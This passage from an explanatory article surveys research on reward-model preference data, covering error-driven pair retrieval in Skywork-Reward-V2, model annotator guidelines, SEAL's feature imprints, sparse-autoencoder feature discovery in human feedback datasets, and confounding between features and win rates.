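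5. The reward model trains on the new labels, and the process starts again. Liu and colleagues ran it eight times.

The number of pairs fetched depends on how badly the reward model did:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8\,(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets $\lceil\;\rceil$ mean rounding up to a whole number.

| Probability $p$ | Calculation | Pairs fetched |
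|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Wrong winner | 8 |
| 0.4 | Wrong winner | 8 |
| 0.51 | 8 × 0.49 = 3.92 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 | 1 |

A narrow error yields as many pairs as a serious one, but crossing 0.5 halves the number of pairs. Because of the rounding, even a confident correct answer yields one pair, which keeps some variety in the new data.

The method works without a name for the weakness. If the reward model fails on trips for people with limited mobility, the search can find more such prompts even though they are a small part of Advice seeking. But it finds errors only where gold pairs exist, and a mistaken gold label makes it retrieve eight pairs for a problem the reward model doesn't have. It also searches by prompt and attributes, not by the text of the answers. If the real fault is a bias toward long answers, more prompts about travel may not bring in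 the pairs that would correct it.

It is still unclear whether choosing pairs by error works better than choosing them at random. The researchers ran an ablation, a test that adds or removes one component at a time, but every version used the same random sample of unverified pairs. Adding similar gold examples to the language models' instructions raised the score by 0.9 points, which is evidence for step 3 rather than step 2.

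### Detailed guidelines for a model annotator

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found no benefit from giving a language model guidelines written for each item, though such guidelines could be more useful to a model than to a person, since a model doesn't tire of reading them. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score answers from 0 to 9 under six sets of instructions and turned the scores into preference pairs. They then trained the same generator on each set of pairs using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the generator without a separate reward model.

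| Instructions for the model annotator | Generator's average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (generator before training) | 34.03 |
| Score one answer | 43.45 |
| Score two answers side by side | 41.47 |
| The same, with a short explanation | 41.75 |
| The same, with a general scoring guide | 41.30 |
| The same, with a guide and an explanation | 41.23 |
| The same, with questions written for the prompt | 40.33 |

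The simplest instructions did best. General guides and explanations made almost no difference, and prompt-specific questions lowered the result by 0.9 points compared with a general guide and an explanation. He and colleagues suspect that a checklist narrows the model's judgement. They report that key experiments gave consistent results with another annotator model and other prompts.

The test put detailed guidelines at a disadvantage, though. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote the four to seven questions for each prompt, and nobody edited them. For a request to summarise a marketing method in bullet points, one question was whether the points are "concise and easy to understand", which could be asked of almost any summary. The annotator also had to base its score on the number of questions it answered yes to, so a trivial requirement could count as much as an important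 one. And the guidelines were tested only in the side-by-side format, which did worse than single scoring even without guidelines. Good guidelines might therefore still help a model that scores one answer at a time.

Skywork-Reward-V2 used stronger models to write its guidelines and had people edit them for the gold set, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest paying for fact-checking before paying for longer instructions.

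Single scores also have the advantage of showing whether both answers are bad. He et al. kept the score differences between answers similar but varied their quality. A generator trained on pairs whose winner scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better than one trained on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less.

### What a reward model has learned to reward

A fixed list of features can also help explain a finished reward model. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in Anthropic-HH for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are targets that training should instil. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, are "spoilers" that a reward model may learn by accident.

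They then estimated how much each feature adds to the score. If $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 when text $t_i$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i.$$

The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs the effect of the prompt, which both answers share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what the features don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the "feature imprint". For harmlessness, it was −0.85 in a reward model not trained on Anthropic-HH and 2.09 in a version that was. For eloquence, it fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So if two answers are otherwise alike, the version trained on Anthropic-HH should score a harmless but clumsy one 2.09 − 0.81 = 1.28 points above a harmful but eloquent one.

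A second measure, "alignment resistance", is the share of pairs in which the reward model still gives the higher score to the answer that people rejected. It was 26%, even though the model had trained on this dataset:

| Reward model's choice before and after training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 26% | 74% |
| Right both times | 48% | 86% |
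| Wrong both times | 18% | 34% |
| Right, then wrong | 8% | 47% |

"Right" here means only that the model matched the human label. GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness for 73% of all pairs, so the last column can cover only the remaining 27%. Revel and colleagues also read pairs themselves and often could not tell the answers apart. Much of the resistance may come from pairs that hardly differ.

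### Blind spots that models share

Where the reward model disagreed with the human label both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with it too. The human labels may be wrong, as Yeh and colleagues found for some pairs in the same dataset, or the two models may share a bias, perhaps because they were trained on similar text. Revel and colleagues think that the models' shared standard of helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes differs from the annotators'. They regard model labels as at least as reliable as human ones, but found that some labels depended on which model assigned them, and they warn of circularity when language models assess the alignment of language models.

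Skywork-Reward-V2 offers better evidence on when agreement between models means something. In its second stage, reward models helped decide which of the remaining millions of pairs to keep and which labels to reverse. Liu and colleagues had people check a sample of these decisions:

| Reward models making the decision | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
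| Older model, Llama version | 69% | 57% |
| Older model, Gemma version | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| New model trained only on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| The same, with the best model from the first stage | 86% | 92% |

Requiring the two older models to agree was no better than using the Gemma version alone, as expected if the two models make the same mistakes. Training on human-verified pairs helped far more.

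Liu and colleagues also repeated the first stage without human guidance. After eight rounds, the reward model scored 74.2, compared with 79.0 with guidance. When the researchers reversed the labels they had judged wrong, the scores were 74.5 without guidance and 83.0 with it. So human judgements correct errors that the language models would otherwise pass on. This evidence is less convincing for subjective pairs, where people and language models may have worked from the same guideline. A small test set labelled by people who never see machine-written attributes would show whether any shared bias remains.

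### Discovering features in the preference data

Both the five attributes and SEAL's 19 features can only answer questions that someone has already asked. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, look for features without a list:

1. A language model turns each answer into a vector, and the program subtracts one vector from the other. An algorithm called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair.
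2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop it if the results don't match the feature.
3. A regression estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, allowing for the difference in length.

The first two steps don't use the annotators' choices, so a developer can find out which preferences a dataset can measure before paying for any comparisons. If neither answer about the weekend trip mentions cost, no number of annotators can reveal whether people prefer a cheap trip. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values. PRISM's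 answers differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ more in content.

The third step finds the preferences that annotators express. Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. Here are some of the effects, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
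| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Anthropic-HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The features capture much, but not all, of what can be predicted. Movva and colleagues had models predict how likely response A was to win, then measured the chance that a model gave a higher probability to a random pair won by A than to a random pair won by B. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and an ordinary reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They also matched 60.4% of annotators' written reasons, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that were not active in the pair.

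The refusals on LMArena show why this is useful. Many of the refused requests were harmful, and users tended to choose the answer that complied. A reward model trained on these choices scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. The users probably did prefer the answers that complied, so the reversal did not correct mistakes in the labels. The researchers decided that a reward model should not learn that preference.

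The method can also find preferences that differ between people. In Community Alignment, most annotators prefer lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. The method is of little use for studying correctness. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objective answers because text vectors are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

Other researchers look for features inside reward models instead of in the data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a feature that responds to privacy and responsible communication. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from such features, including one for untrue remarks. These features can show what a model responds to, but not whether annotators cared about it.

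### Predicting a choice without causing it

Movva and colleagues read examples behind the sustainability finding and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to many of the prompts. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, because about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

A feature can even seem harmful when it has no effect at all. Suppose that answers about trips win 30% of comparisons if they leave out prices and 65% if they include them, whether or not they mention sustainability. If 80% of the answers that mention sustainability leave out prices, and only 30% of the others do, the win rates are

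$$0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 65\% = 37\%, \qquad 0.3 \times 30\% + 0.7 \times 65\% = 54.5\%.$$

Sustainability appears to cost an answer 17.5 points, although annotators only cared about prices.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause people's choices. They argue that the analysis still gives a useful warning, because a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it is the cause. For example, a reward model trained on these data may give sustainable options lower scores even when a user asks for them. The researchers treat the descriptions as a starting point and advise reading pairs with high and low values of a feature.

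To find the cause, a researcher has to change one feature and keep the rest the same. Revel and colleagues did this for their reward model by having a language model rewrite the tone of 1% of the pairs without changing the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only positive tone had a significant effect. Making the chosen answer less positive, or the rejected one more positive, raised the odds of a new mismatch by about 12%. The same method would work with annotators. They could compare answer B with a copy that leaves out the energy savings, and a few hundred such pairs would show whether mentioning sustainability itself makes them less likely to choose an answer.
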